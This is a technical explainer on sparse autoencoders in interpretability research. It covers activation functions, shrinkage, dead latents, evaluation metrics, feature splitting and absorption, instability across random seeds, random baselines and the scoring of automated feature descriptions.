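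Sparsity reduces interference because concepts that are rarely present rarely occur together. Suppose there are three concepts, each present independently of the others. If each is present half the time, 57% of the inputs that contain any concept contain more than one. If each is present 1% of the time, the share is about 1%. Real layers also have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so concept directions can be much closer to perpendicular than in a space with only a few dimensions, and several concepts can be present at once with little interference.

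The error in the second row, where the reconstruction is halved, comes from the encoder, because the dictionary is correct. The latents (1, 1, 0) would reconstruct the vector perfectly, and a classical dictionary-learning algorithm would find them by searching for the best latents separately for each input. A sparse autoencoder replaces this search with a single fixed calculation, which is less accurate but practical for the vast number of activations that a language model produces. Shi and colleagues describe an argument that this restriction is also desirable, because the network's own layers apply similar one-step calculations and so might be unable to use information that only a long search can recover. This argument was untested when its proponents made it.

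### Why this is not a small VAE

A sparse autoencoder and a VAE both reconstruct their input through a layer of latents. The VAEs that Locatello and colleagues trained had only ten latents, each with a value for every image, while a sparse autoencoder can have millions, nearly all of them zero on any one input. The VAE methods also push latents towards independence. The sparse autoencoder's loss has no term for independence, so latents for "black plumage" and "red patch" can be active together on every red-winged blackbird.

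Unlike the VAE's Gaussian prior, the sparsity penalty favours some rotations of the latents over others, but not strongly enough to guarantee a unique dictionary. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on Llama 3.1 8B, changing just the random seed, and only about a tenth of the features matched.

The decoders differ too. A sparse autoencoder's decoder only adds directions together, so one can calculate exactly how much each feature contributes to the reconstruction.

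### Choosing which latents stay active

The L1 penalty is meant to limit how many latents are active, but it also makes the active ones too small, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength s and the decoder already has the right direction for it. If the latent takes the value a, the loss is (s − a)² + λa, which is smallest when a = s − λ/2. With λ = 1, a concept of strength 1 produces a latent value of only 0.5, and a concept weaker than 0.5 does not activate its latent at all.

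Gao and colleagues checked for shrinkage by fixing which latents were active and then choosing the values that gave the best reconstruction. In autoencoders trained with the L1 penalty, the best values were larger on average than the values the encoder produced. Using the best values closed only part of the gap to a better method, so shrinkage was not the only problem.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed the Gated sparse autoencoder, in which one part of the encoder determines whether a latent is active and another determines how strongly it activates. The L1 penalty applies only to the first part, which removes the shrinkage the penalty would otherwise cause. The Gated version needed about half as many active latents for similar reconstruction quality. According to Shi and colleagues, most of the gain came from better directions, and only a small part came from the corrected activation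 sizes.

Newer methods drop the L1 penalty altogether:

- **TopK** keeps the k largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. The loss then needs only the reconstruction term.
- **BatchTopK** pools the latents from a batch of B inputs and keeps the B × k largest, so that k is only an average.
- **JumpReLU** gives each latent a threshold θ. Values above the threshold stay unchanged, and the rest become zero.

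The table below applies each rule to two invented inputs with four latents each. Input A contains three clear concepts, and input B contains one. The small numbers are noise from interference.

| Rule | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5, 4, 3, 0.5 | 2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 |
| ReLU, with every bias lowered by 1 | 4, 3, 2, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 5, 4, 0, 0 | 2, 0.4, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
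| JumpReLU, θ = 1 | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |

A plain ReLU lets the noise through. Lowering the biases removes the noise but makes the values of the real concepts too small. TopK keeps the values accurate, but it requires exactly two active latents per input, so it drops a concept from A and lets noise through in B. The last two rules handle both inputs correctly.

In BatchTopK, the latents for one input depend on the other inputs in the batch. Barez and colleagues explain that users avoid this after training by switching to a single fixed threshold for all latents. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports better reconstruction than TopK at the same average sparsity, but does not test whether people find the features as interpretable as TopK's.

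JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) trains it with the loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀, where ‖f‖₀ is the number of active latents. The penalty is the same for large and small active latents, so it does not push their values down. A tiny change to a threshold usually has no effect on the loss for a given input, so ordinary training methods cannot tell which way to adjust it. But the average loss over the whole dataset does change smoothly, because some inputs always lie close to the threshold. The training procedure uses those inputs to estimate the change, then raises the threshold if the penalty would fall by more than the reconstruction error would rise, and lowers it otherwise.

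On activations from Gemma 2 9B, with 131,000 latents, JumpReLU reconstructed more accurately than the Gated method and at least as accurately as TopK. Features from the three methods were about equally interpretable in human ratings and automated tests. However, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes results as mixed when JumpReLU is compared with BatchTopK on how well the language model still predicts text.

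### Dead features

Many latents in a large dictionary stop activating during training. A latent that is always zero contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so training has little information to improve it, and it tends to stay at zero. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated on any of the last 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their latents died.

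They made two changes to reduce the number of dead latents. First, they set the encoder's initial weights equal to the dictionary directions, as in the example in the plane, so each latent starts out responding to its own direction. Second, they added another loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the active ones have missed, so that dead latents can become active again. With both changes, only 7% of the latents in their largest dictionary were dead.

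Dead latents are harder to recover in very sparse autoencoders. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) used TopK autoencoders with 2,048 to 16,384 latents and found that those with the fewest active latents took much longer to recover their dead ones, and some never fully recovered them.

A few JumpReLU and TopK features are active on more than 10% of tokens, and these tend to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of the total in the dictionaries with 131,000 latents.

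### Measuring what a dictionary misses

Three measures are standard. The first is **reconstruction error**, the average of ‖x − x̂‖². Researchers usually divide it by the error from always predicting the average activation vector. One minus this ratio is the fraction of variance explained, so a ratio of 0.2 means that the dictionary explains 80% of the variance.

The second measure is **L0**, the average number of active latents per input. Reconstruction error means little without it, because a dictionary can always reconstruct better by using more latents. Even a dictionary that does well on both measures may explain nothing. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly with one active latent, by having a separate direction for each vector.

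The third is **loss recovered**, which puts a number on faithfulness to the output. It compares three values of the language model's loss, meaning how badly the model predicts the next token:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_rec − L_orig) / (L_zero − L_orig).

L_orig is the loss of the unmodified model, L_rec is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the layer's activations, and L_zero is the loss when zeros replace them. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that is no better than zeros scores 0%. If the three losses are 2.0, 2.2 and 12.0, the score is 1 − 0.2/10 = 98%.

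This percentage makes the autoencoder look better than it is, because setting a whole layer to zero damages the model so badly that the denominator becomes very large. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary for GPT-4 that scored 98.2%, yet with the reconstruction inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of its compute. They recommend reporting that comparison instead. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses zeros, but some researchers replace the activations with their average, which gives scores that cannot be compared with scores based on zeros.

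A good reconstruction of the activations does not ensure good predictions, because squared error gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, whether or not the network uses them. Shi and colleagues describe an example from Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary sparse autoencoder had 593 latents near one such direction, although disturbing that direction barely changed the output after the first token. Braun and colleagues also trained "end-to-end" autoencoders, whose main objective is to preserve the model's predictions. The version that also had to reconstruct the activations of later layers had two latents for the same direction.

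### What researchers have extracted

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. One of its features responds to phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) reports that many other features have no clear pattern or are also active on text unrelated to their apparent meaning. It estimates that fully mapping a frontier model's concepts might require billions or trillions of features.

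Anthropic trained a dictionary with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet in the same year, but only about 12 million of them were ever active. Shi and colleagues report that each of the three dictionaries for that model explained at least 65% of the variance.

Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations more accurately, but with diminishing returns. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variance as 0.186 + 2.708 × M^(−0.317), where M is the number of latents. The formula gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million. The predicted share never falls below 18.6%, although that limit is an extrapolation beyond the sizes they measured. Activations may contain dense structure that no short sum of directions can capture.

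Most researchers now use dictionaries that others have released, which tend to cover many layers rather than one layer in great detail. *Gemma Scope* (2024) provides more than 400 JumpReLU autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, including every layer of the two smaller ones. According to Shi and colleagues, training them took more than 20% of the computing power used for GPT-3. Similar collections exist for the Llama and Qwen models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added one for Qwen3, with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, trained to have 80 or 160 active at a time. Doubling the number of active latents hardly changed the variance explained but generally improved the model's predictions, which again suggests that the two measures capture different things.

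Researchers have also applied sparse autoencoders to vision models such as DINOv2, where they find many recurring visual patterns. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) observe that these patterns are harder to name than features in a language model, which can often be linked directly to words, because someone has to look at the images. They also show that sparse autoencoders closely resemble concept bottlenecks, since both learn a set of directions in activation space and give each input a nonnegative score for each direction. The difference is that a bottleneck chooses directions that match people's labels, while a sparse autoencoder chooses directions that reconstruct the activations.

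Nearly every dictionary still applies to only one model, so researchers have to train and label a new dictionary for each model they study. *SharedSAE* (2026) proposes a common dictionary that can be attached to other language models without changing its features or their descriptions.

There is no agreed best design. Shi and colleagues describe SAEBench, a benchmark that compared more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs on eight measures. Among dictionaries with 65,000 latents, the Matryoshka design did best on five of the eight measures, although its reconstructions were only average. Matryoshka requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations by itself, before the remaining features add detail. A later audit recommended against using two of the eight measures. Enlarging the dictionaries from 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and automated interpretability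 scores for every design. It also increased absorption in every design except Matryoshka. Absorption occurs when a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one has taken its place.

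## How the sparsity penalty distorts features

The training loss of a sparse autoencoder has no term for whether the latents match concepts. A dictionary that splits or merges concepts can therefore have a lower loss than one with a separate latent for each concept.

### Splitting

In feature splitting, a single latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several more specific latents in a larger one. For example, a "mathematics" latent might split into latents for algebra and geometry. The larger dictionary has room for a separate direction that fits each topic more closely than the average direction the small dictionary uses for both.

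In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a simple split in a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents. One latent was active on tokens that start with a lower-case "l", and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". To detect splits, they trained a classifier on the single most useful latent for each letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split if adding a latent raised the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 is high only if a classifier misses few cases and gives few false alarms.) They found more splits in sparser dictionaries.

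Splitting does little harm by itself, because a user who wants the general concept can combine its parts. But there is no obvious point at which splitting should stop. Chanin and colleagues describe earlier work that trained a second sparse autoencoder on the first one's dictionary directions. The second autoencoder split an "Einstein" feature into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

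### Why the penalty causes absorption

Splitting does more damage when the general feature stays in the dictionary but no longer activates on some of the inputs it should activate on. Chanin and colleagues named this absorption, and it follows directly from the sparsity penalty.

Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and q the direction for the word "short". Both have length 1, and they are perpendicular. The activation vector is p for most words that start with S and p + q for "short". The direction q never occurs without p, because "short" always starts with S. Two dictionaries reconstruct these vectors perfectly:

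| Dictionary | Latents for other S-words | Latents for "short" | L1 penalty for "short" (× λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and q | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| p and the merged direction (p + q)/√2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

The merged direction must also have length 1, so its latent has to be √2, or about 1.41, to produce p + q. The second dictionary has a lower sparsity penalty on "short" and no higher penalty on any other word, so training favours it. Its "starts with S" latent is zero on "short", which the encoder can easily achieve with a weight of 1 on p and −1 on q, because the two contributions cancel when both are present.

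Replacing the L1 penalty does not remove the incentive for absorption. In methods that penalize the number of active latents, such as JumpReLU, the merger lowers the penalty from 2 to 1. In TopK, it frees a place for another latent. Chanin and colleagues also prove that the L1 penalty falls steadily as the specific latent takes over more of the general direction. With directions of length 1, it has already fallen from 2 to 1.62 at the halfway point, so training can move into absorption gradually.

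The argument requires that q never occur without p. If q sometimes occurred alone, the merged direction would add an unwanted p, and the autoencoder could not subtract it because the ReLU prevents negative latents. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one occurred only alongside another, its latent absorbed the other's direction, and the two remaining features were unaffected.

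### Absorption in a language model

The "short" example comes from a real dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One of its latents looks like a "starts with S" feature and has an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not activate on "short". A linear probe trained on labels can still predict the first letter from the same layer's activations.

A different latent, active on variants of the word "short", supplies the missing information. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to the probe's "starts with S" direction as the main latent's is, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Setting it to zero damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. Once the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, zeroing it had no significant effect.

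To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues looked for words whose first letter the probe identifies correctly while all the main latents for that letter are inactive. They counted such a word as a case of absorption if one other latent pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction and affected the answer much more than any other latent did. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe identifies correctly. They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries.

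These rates are probably too low, because the test misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent is only weakened. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where the model has already copied the first letter to the position where it will answer. *SAEBench* (2025) extends the measure to partial absorption and all layers.

In absorption, a latent fails to activate on some inputs that fit its name. The usual way of naming features cannot reveal this, because it relies on the inputs that activate a latent most, and these don't show where the latent wrongly stays inactive. Chanin and colleagues worry about uses such as detecting bias or deception, where a missed case matters. Adjusting the sparsity mostly trades one error for another. In very sparse dictionaries, first-letter latents were reliable when active but missed many words. Latents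 in less sparse dictionaries missed fewer words but raised more false alarms, and no dictionary's latents matched the probe.

### Do nested dictionaries prevent absorption?

The Matryoshka design addresses the cause by requiring the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input by itself. If the "starts with S" latent is in that part and the "short" latent is in a later one, the first part's reconstruction error increases when "starts with S" is inactive on the word "short".

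Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues tested this idea on images in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026). They trained six kinds of sparse autoencoder on the outputs of image encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2. They then linked a general parent feature to a specific child feature if the parent was usually active when the child was.

Matryoshka autoencoders reduced complete absorption, but partial absorption persisted. When a parent latent and its child were both active, the parent tended to be weaker when the child was stronger. A user who read activations as strength of evidence would conclude that an image with a very clear tennis racket had less to do with tennis than an image with a less clear one.

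The Matryoshka version with nested dictionary sizes learned mostly abstract features, with no clear order from general to specific. The other version nests sparsity limits, so the few most active latents must reconstruct the input before further latents are added. It was the only method whose hierarchies regularly went beyond two levels. One hierarchy went from birds to chickens to roosters, hens and eggs, although it also included angels among the birds.

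Building the hierarchy into the architecture worked less well. The hierarchical autoencoder H-SAE makes parent and child features active together, but its children were often more abstract than their parents or had no clear meaning. A matching pursuit autoencoder repeatedly selects features that explain what is still missing from the reconstruction. On CLIP, so few similar features were active together that the researchers could not build a hierarchy.

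All these results except H-SAE's depend on how the researchers linked the features, and their method leaves out any parent that is usually inactive when its child is active. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse autoencoder with consistent parents and children might be more useful than a sparser one without that consistency.

### Another seed, another dictionary

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of the two dictionaries one to one so as to maximise the average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and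 0 for perpendicular ones.)

Two dictionaries trained with different seeds shared 42% of their features for Pythia 160M, a small model, with about 33,000 latents per dictionary, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000. Training more dictionaries increased the overlap only slowly. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unshared features had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another dictionary responded to something unrelated.

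Absorption is probably not the main reason dictionaries differ. It increases with sparsity and longer training, but Paulo and Belrose found that both made dictionaries more alike. They attribute the differences to the loss having many separate local minima that training can settle into.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, ran a larger test with 96 seeds on one layer of GPT-2. They call a feature stable if a similar direction appears in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appears in at most 5%. They also compared several types of autoencoder at similar sparsity, each with 16,384 latents:

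| Type | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

Newer designs abandoned the L1 penalty because it shrinks the latents, but it gives by far the most reproducible features, along with the worst reconstruction. More training does not make TopK's features as reproducible. The share of them that is unstable levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

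Unstable features matter less than you would expect from their number. They are active less often than stable ones, and removing four times as many of them damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones did. Their descriptions tend to be about spelling or punctuation. The word "substring" appears in 39% of these descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

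### Can one make the features reproducible?

Cho and colleagues suspected that features differ between seeds because the training text can include material that the language model never learned to handle. Their FaithfulSAE method trains the autoencoder on text that the model generates itself. On Pythia 2.8B, 29% of the features then matched across two seeds, compared with 13 to 22% for autoencoders trained on collections of instructions and answers. But ordinary web text worked about as well or better. On Llama 3.1 8B, 9.1% of the features matched when the autoencoder was trained on the model's own text, compared with 9.4% and 10.7% for two web collections. Unfamiliar text can make the instability worse, but it does not explain most of it.

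The archetypal autoencoder, which Fel and colleagues developed for vision models, restricts the dictionary instead. It anchors the directions to typical examples derived from the data, so they depend less on the random seed. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, kept the features that recurred most and trained the result briefly. The new dictionary was more stable than an ordinary one and reconstructed almost as well, though it required training several dictionaries first.

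Features that recur across training runs can still be wrong. Absorption lowers the loss for every seed, so many runs could learn a "starts with S" feature that does not activate on "short". Two dictionaries can also have similar features because they started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's researchers that every Gemma Scope dictionary had started from the same seed, so the similarity between dictionaries for neighbouring layers may be partly due to the shared seed.

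### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some instability may arise because a concept is not a single direction. Suppose a model represents the days of the week as points around a circle. The three directions from the previous section, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, can reconstruct any point in the circle's plane, and so can three directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Directions from different sets have a cosine similarity of at most 0.5, so a comparison with a threshold of 0.7 would find no shared features, even though both dictionaries capture the same plane.

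Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. A dictionary's unstable features concentrate in fewer dimensions than the stable ones and span a similar space from one seed to the next. The researchers then built artificial data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a shared plane. Features outside the plane reappeared in nearly every run, but those inside it did so only about a quarter of the time. The experiment shows that shared planes are enough to cause instability, but not that they cause all of it in real models.

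For such concepts, a user would have to name a group of latents together, much as Marconato and colleagues do for factors with no natural order, because a list of single features would show only arbitrary pieces of the concept.

### When is a sparse dictionary unique?

Classical mathematics gives conditions under which the data allow only one dictionary. Suppose that every activation vector is exactly a weighted sum of at most k directions. If two different sets of latents produced the same vector, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. The latents for a known dictionary are therefore unique if no set of 2k directions can add up to zero with weights that are not all zero. For the dictionary itself to be unique, apart from reordering and rescaling, the data must also contain enough examples of every combination of k directions,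 in varied strengths.

Language cannot meet that last condition, because any text that contains "short" also contains a word that starts with S. The two dictionaries in the absorption example fit the same data perfectly. The first condition also looks doubtful, since the fit by Engels and colleagues suggests that part of the activations is not a sum of a few directions.

Nobody can check every set of 2k directions in a large dictionary, so researchers often use a simpler test. Let μ be the largest overlap between any two directions, measured by cosine similarity without its sign. The latents are unique if

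k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

This test is far too strict for typical sparse autoencoders. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 directions for the 2,304-dimensional activations of Gemma 2 2B. With that many directions in the space, some pair must overlap by at least 0.02, however training arranges them. The guarantee therefore covers at most 24 active latents, but these dictionaries used between 80 and 320. If related concepts have related directions, as Barez and colleagues expect, some pairs in real dictionaries overlap more than this minimum, and the guarantee covers even fewer latents.

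Recovery is possible even without passing the test. Korznikov and colleagues generated synthetic data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, whereas the guarantee covers at most five. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none, even though all three explained about 67% of the variance.

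With more realistic data, in which some directions were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three between 7 and 9%. They found almost only the most common directions. Every method explained 71% of the variance, so explained variance did not show which dictionary was closest to the truth. The task was also easier than learning from real text, because the features occurred independently and each autoencoder had the correct number of latents.

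### Features from a network that has learned nothing

Researchers can't compare a real dictionary with the true features, so they often judge it by how well a language model's descriptions of its features predict their activity. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to autoencoders trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to autoencoders trained on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models.

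A random network can produce describable features because text is already sparse. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare, and a random network that gives it the same input vector each time tends to produce similar activations for it. An autoencoder can then learn a latent for that word, and "active on 'serendipitous'" describes that latent very well. When the researchers gave each token a new random vector at every occurrence, the scores fell almost to chance.

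In the random networks, most latents at every depth responded to one or a few tokens, whereas in the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that the average description score is inadequate, not that autoencoders learn nothing from trained networks.

Work from 2026 supports this reading. Gerasimov and colleagues found that few features of a randomly initialised GPT-2 recurred across seeds, although the features' descriptions could still score well. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) measures how much the directions in a dictionary vary in leverage, a statistic for how hard each direction is to replace with the others. This variation separated a trained SmolLM2 model from its random copy in all ten layers tested, but the evidence comes from only one pair of models.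 Outside language, *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) reports that standard scores also fail to separate a trained particle-physics network from an untrained one.

### Do random dictionaries work as well?

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised the dictionary instead. In one version, the directions stayed at their random starting values. In a "soft-frozen" version, they could move as long as their cosine similarity to those values stayed at 0.8 or more. A third version fixed the encoder's weights at random values.

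The soft-frozen dictionaries performed almost as well as fully trained ones. In one comparison, they explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the fully trained dictionaries. In another, their descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90. They did slightly better in some tests of whether changing latents could edit one fact, such as the country that Paris is in, without changing others.

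"Soft-frozen" directions are far from random, however. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to it, and training determines which way it moves. Completely frozen directions did clearly worse. They explained 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on fact editing, where trained dictionaries scored 0.72 to 0.74. They matched trained directions on only some measures. For example, when a classifier used only the single best latent for a concept such as sentiment, both reached an accuracy of 0.70 at one sparsity level. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

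Trained dictionaries do better than random ones on more demanding tests. Shi and colleagues point out that the gap in classification widens to between 3.0 and 7.9% of the trained dictionary's score when the classifier uses five latents. They also cite a test on the part of a language model that identifies who received something in sentences such as "John gave a drink to Mary". In that test, random directions were markedly worse than trained ones for controlling the model's answer by changing a few latents.

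*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares trained features with those of a random encoder that has the same width and about the same average number of active features. The task is to find corresponding entries in different collections, such as lists of anatomical terms. The score is 1 if the correct entry always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. On the biomedical collections, the trained features led by 0.10 to 0.13, and the random features scored lower than the original activations.

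## Do sparse features match the concepts people use?

Researchers usually have a language model name sparse features because there are tens of thousands of them. A name can be wrong because the language model described the feature badly or because the feature does not match any concept that people have.

### How a language model names a feature

OpenAI researchers developed the usual procedure for describing neurons and scoring the descriptions, and Cunningham and colleagues adapted it to sparse features. They rescaled a feature's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10 and collected the 20 text fragments on which it was most active. They gave GPT-4 five of these, with the activation on every token, and it wrote a description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the activation on each token of ten other fragments, five highly activating and five random. The score is the correlation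 between the predicted and actual activations. The ten fragments contain only 640 tokens, so most features would hardly be active if all ten were random.

In newer scoring methods, the language model has a simpler task. In detection, it uses the description to predict which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, and the model determines whether they fit the description. The benchmark SAEBench uses a detection score, which *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) expresses as the share of held-out passages that the model classifies correctly. For example, 17 correct passages out of 20 give a score of 0.85.

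Fuzzing and detection scores can catch different mistakes. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a description that gives the right tokens but leaves out their context can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection. For example, the description "apostrophes" fits every token that activates the apostrophe feature Cunningham and colleagues found, but it would wrongly predict that the feature is active in a passage whose only apostrophe is in "don't".

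Some published descriptions of features are wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives an example from Neuronpedia, a website that stores these descriptions. The site describes one feature as web development instructions, but texts written to fit that description did not activate it. The feature responds to the programming language Dart. An automatic description of another feature was "third-person singular verbs", but the feature responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

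### What a high score leaves open

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested whether one could get a high score without using the description. In the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for GPT-2, passages that activate the feature had 1.9 marked tokens on average, and the others had 3.6. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number used in the inactive passages, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive passages) of 97%, compared with 84% for the language models that read the descriptions. A similar rule that wasn't given that number got 90% on 500 new features, again compared with 84% for the language models.

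The descriptions still carry some information about the features. On ordinary passages without such cues, one model's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.33 with the real description and 0.01 with another feature's. Chen also found no evidence that the cues had changed published rankings of dictionaries. However, an accuracy of 84% is not by itself strong support for a description, because a rule that doesn't use the description can score higher.

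Scores for individual features are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text collection, the random sample of examples, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. For the original correlation score on Pythia-160M, the random sample accounted for 59% of the variation in scores, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. On three of the four scores they tested, the ten best features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Average scores were much steadier, so researchers can trust a dictionary's average more than a list of its most interpretable features.

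Yes-or-no scores also ignore how strongly a feature is active. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tested this with 80 artificial features, each highly active in some situations, moderately active in others and otherwise inactive. Each feature had a correct description and one that swapped the high and moderate situations. The yes-or-no and fuzzing-style scores ranked the correct description higher for at most 22 of the 80 features, while a score based on rough activation levels did so for 67. This matters to anyone who reads a latent's value as the strength of a concept. Marconato and colleagues had that use in mind when they made order part of their definition of alignment.

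Descriptions based on a feature's strongest activations cannot reveal absorption, and Korznikov and colleagues found that dictionaries with largely random directions score almost as well as trained ones. Even a perfect description score would show only that someone can describe the feature. Testing whether dictionaries contain the concepts people already use requires human labels.

### Checking features against labelled photographs

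Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used the bird photographs with all 312 original attributes, and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder, with 128 to 4,096 latents, on the outputs of the image encoders CLIP and DINOv2.

They first looked for the latents that best match each attribute, treating every latent as either on or off. The quality of a match is its F1 score:

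F1 = 2 × (photographs with both) / (photographs with the latent on + photographs with the label).

Because a concept can split into several features, the procedure also lets up to three latents represent an attribute together and counts the attribute as present if any of them is on. It picks the best latent, sets aside the photographs that latent accounts for, and looks for the latent that best matches the rest. It stops early if another latent would not improve the F1 score.

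Suppose photographs 1 to 4 show birds with striped bellies. Latent A is on for photographs 1 and 2, so its F1 score is 4/6, or 0.67. Latent B is on for 3, 4 and 5, so its score is 4/7, or 0.57. If we count a photograph when either latent is on, the pair covers all four striped birds plus photograph 5, and the score rises to 8/9, or 0.89.

A latent can match a label well just because their concepts often appear together in the data. For example, a latent for tennis would match the label "sports ball" fairly well, because many pictures of tennis include a ball. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. In 2,933 pairs of bird pictures, the generator changed an attribute of the bird, such as a solid breast to a spotted one. In 2,534 pairs of scenes, it removed one kind of object.

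The TAPAScore for these pairs is the average change in the latents matched to the added attribute minus the average change in those matched to the removed one. Suppose 100 edits turn solid breasts into spotted ones. The latents for "spotted" switch on in 60 pairs and off in 5, an average change of +0.55. The latents for "solid" switch off in 40 and on in 10, an average change of −0.30. The score is 0.55 − (−0.30) = 0.85, out of a maximum of 2. For the scenes, where objects only disappear, the maximum is 1.

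Trained autoencoders had clearly higher matching scores than an untrained autoencoder, whose TAPAScore was close to zero. In one comparison on the everyday scenes, a Matryoshka autoencoder's F1 score was higher than an untrained one's by 0.34 with 256 latents and by 0.40 with 2,048. By contrast, scores on an existing measure of how similar a latent's images are to one another barely differed between trained and untrained autoencoders.

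However, every autoencoder did much worse on the bird attributes than linear probes trained on the labels. The probes used the same encoder outputs, so the information was available, but no small group of latents isolated it.

For TopK autoencoders trained on CLIP's outputs for the birds, matching improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, but the TAPAScore peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary has more latents that happen to coincide with a label without responding to the attribute itself, so Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes.

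Klotz and colleagues also checked the attributes that an edit should have left alone. On average, the readings for these attributes changed in 21% of cases for the birds and 12% for the scenes. They call this drift low, and it is low enough to show that the TAPAScore does not come from latents switching at random. But it is high for anyone who wants each reading to reflect only the attribute it is named after. Bad edits may explain part of the drift, since a blind check rejected about a tenth of the bird pairs that the automatic filter had passed.

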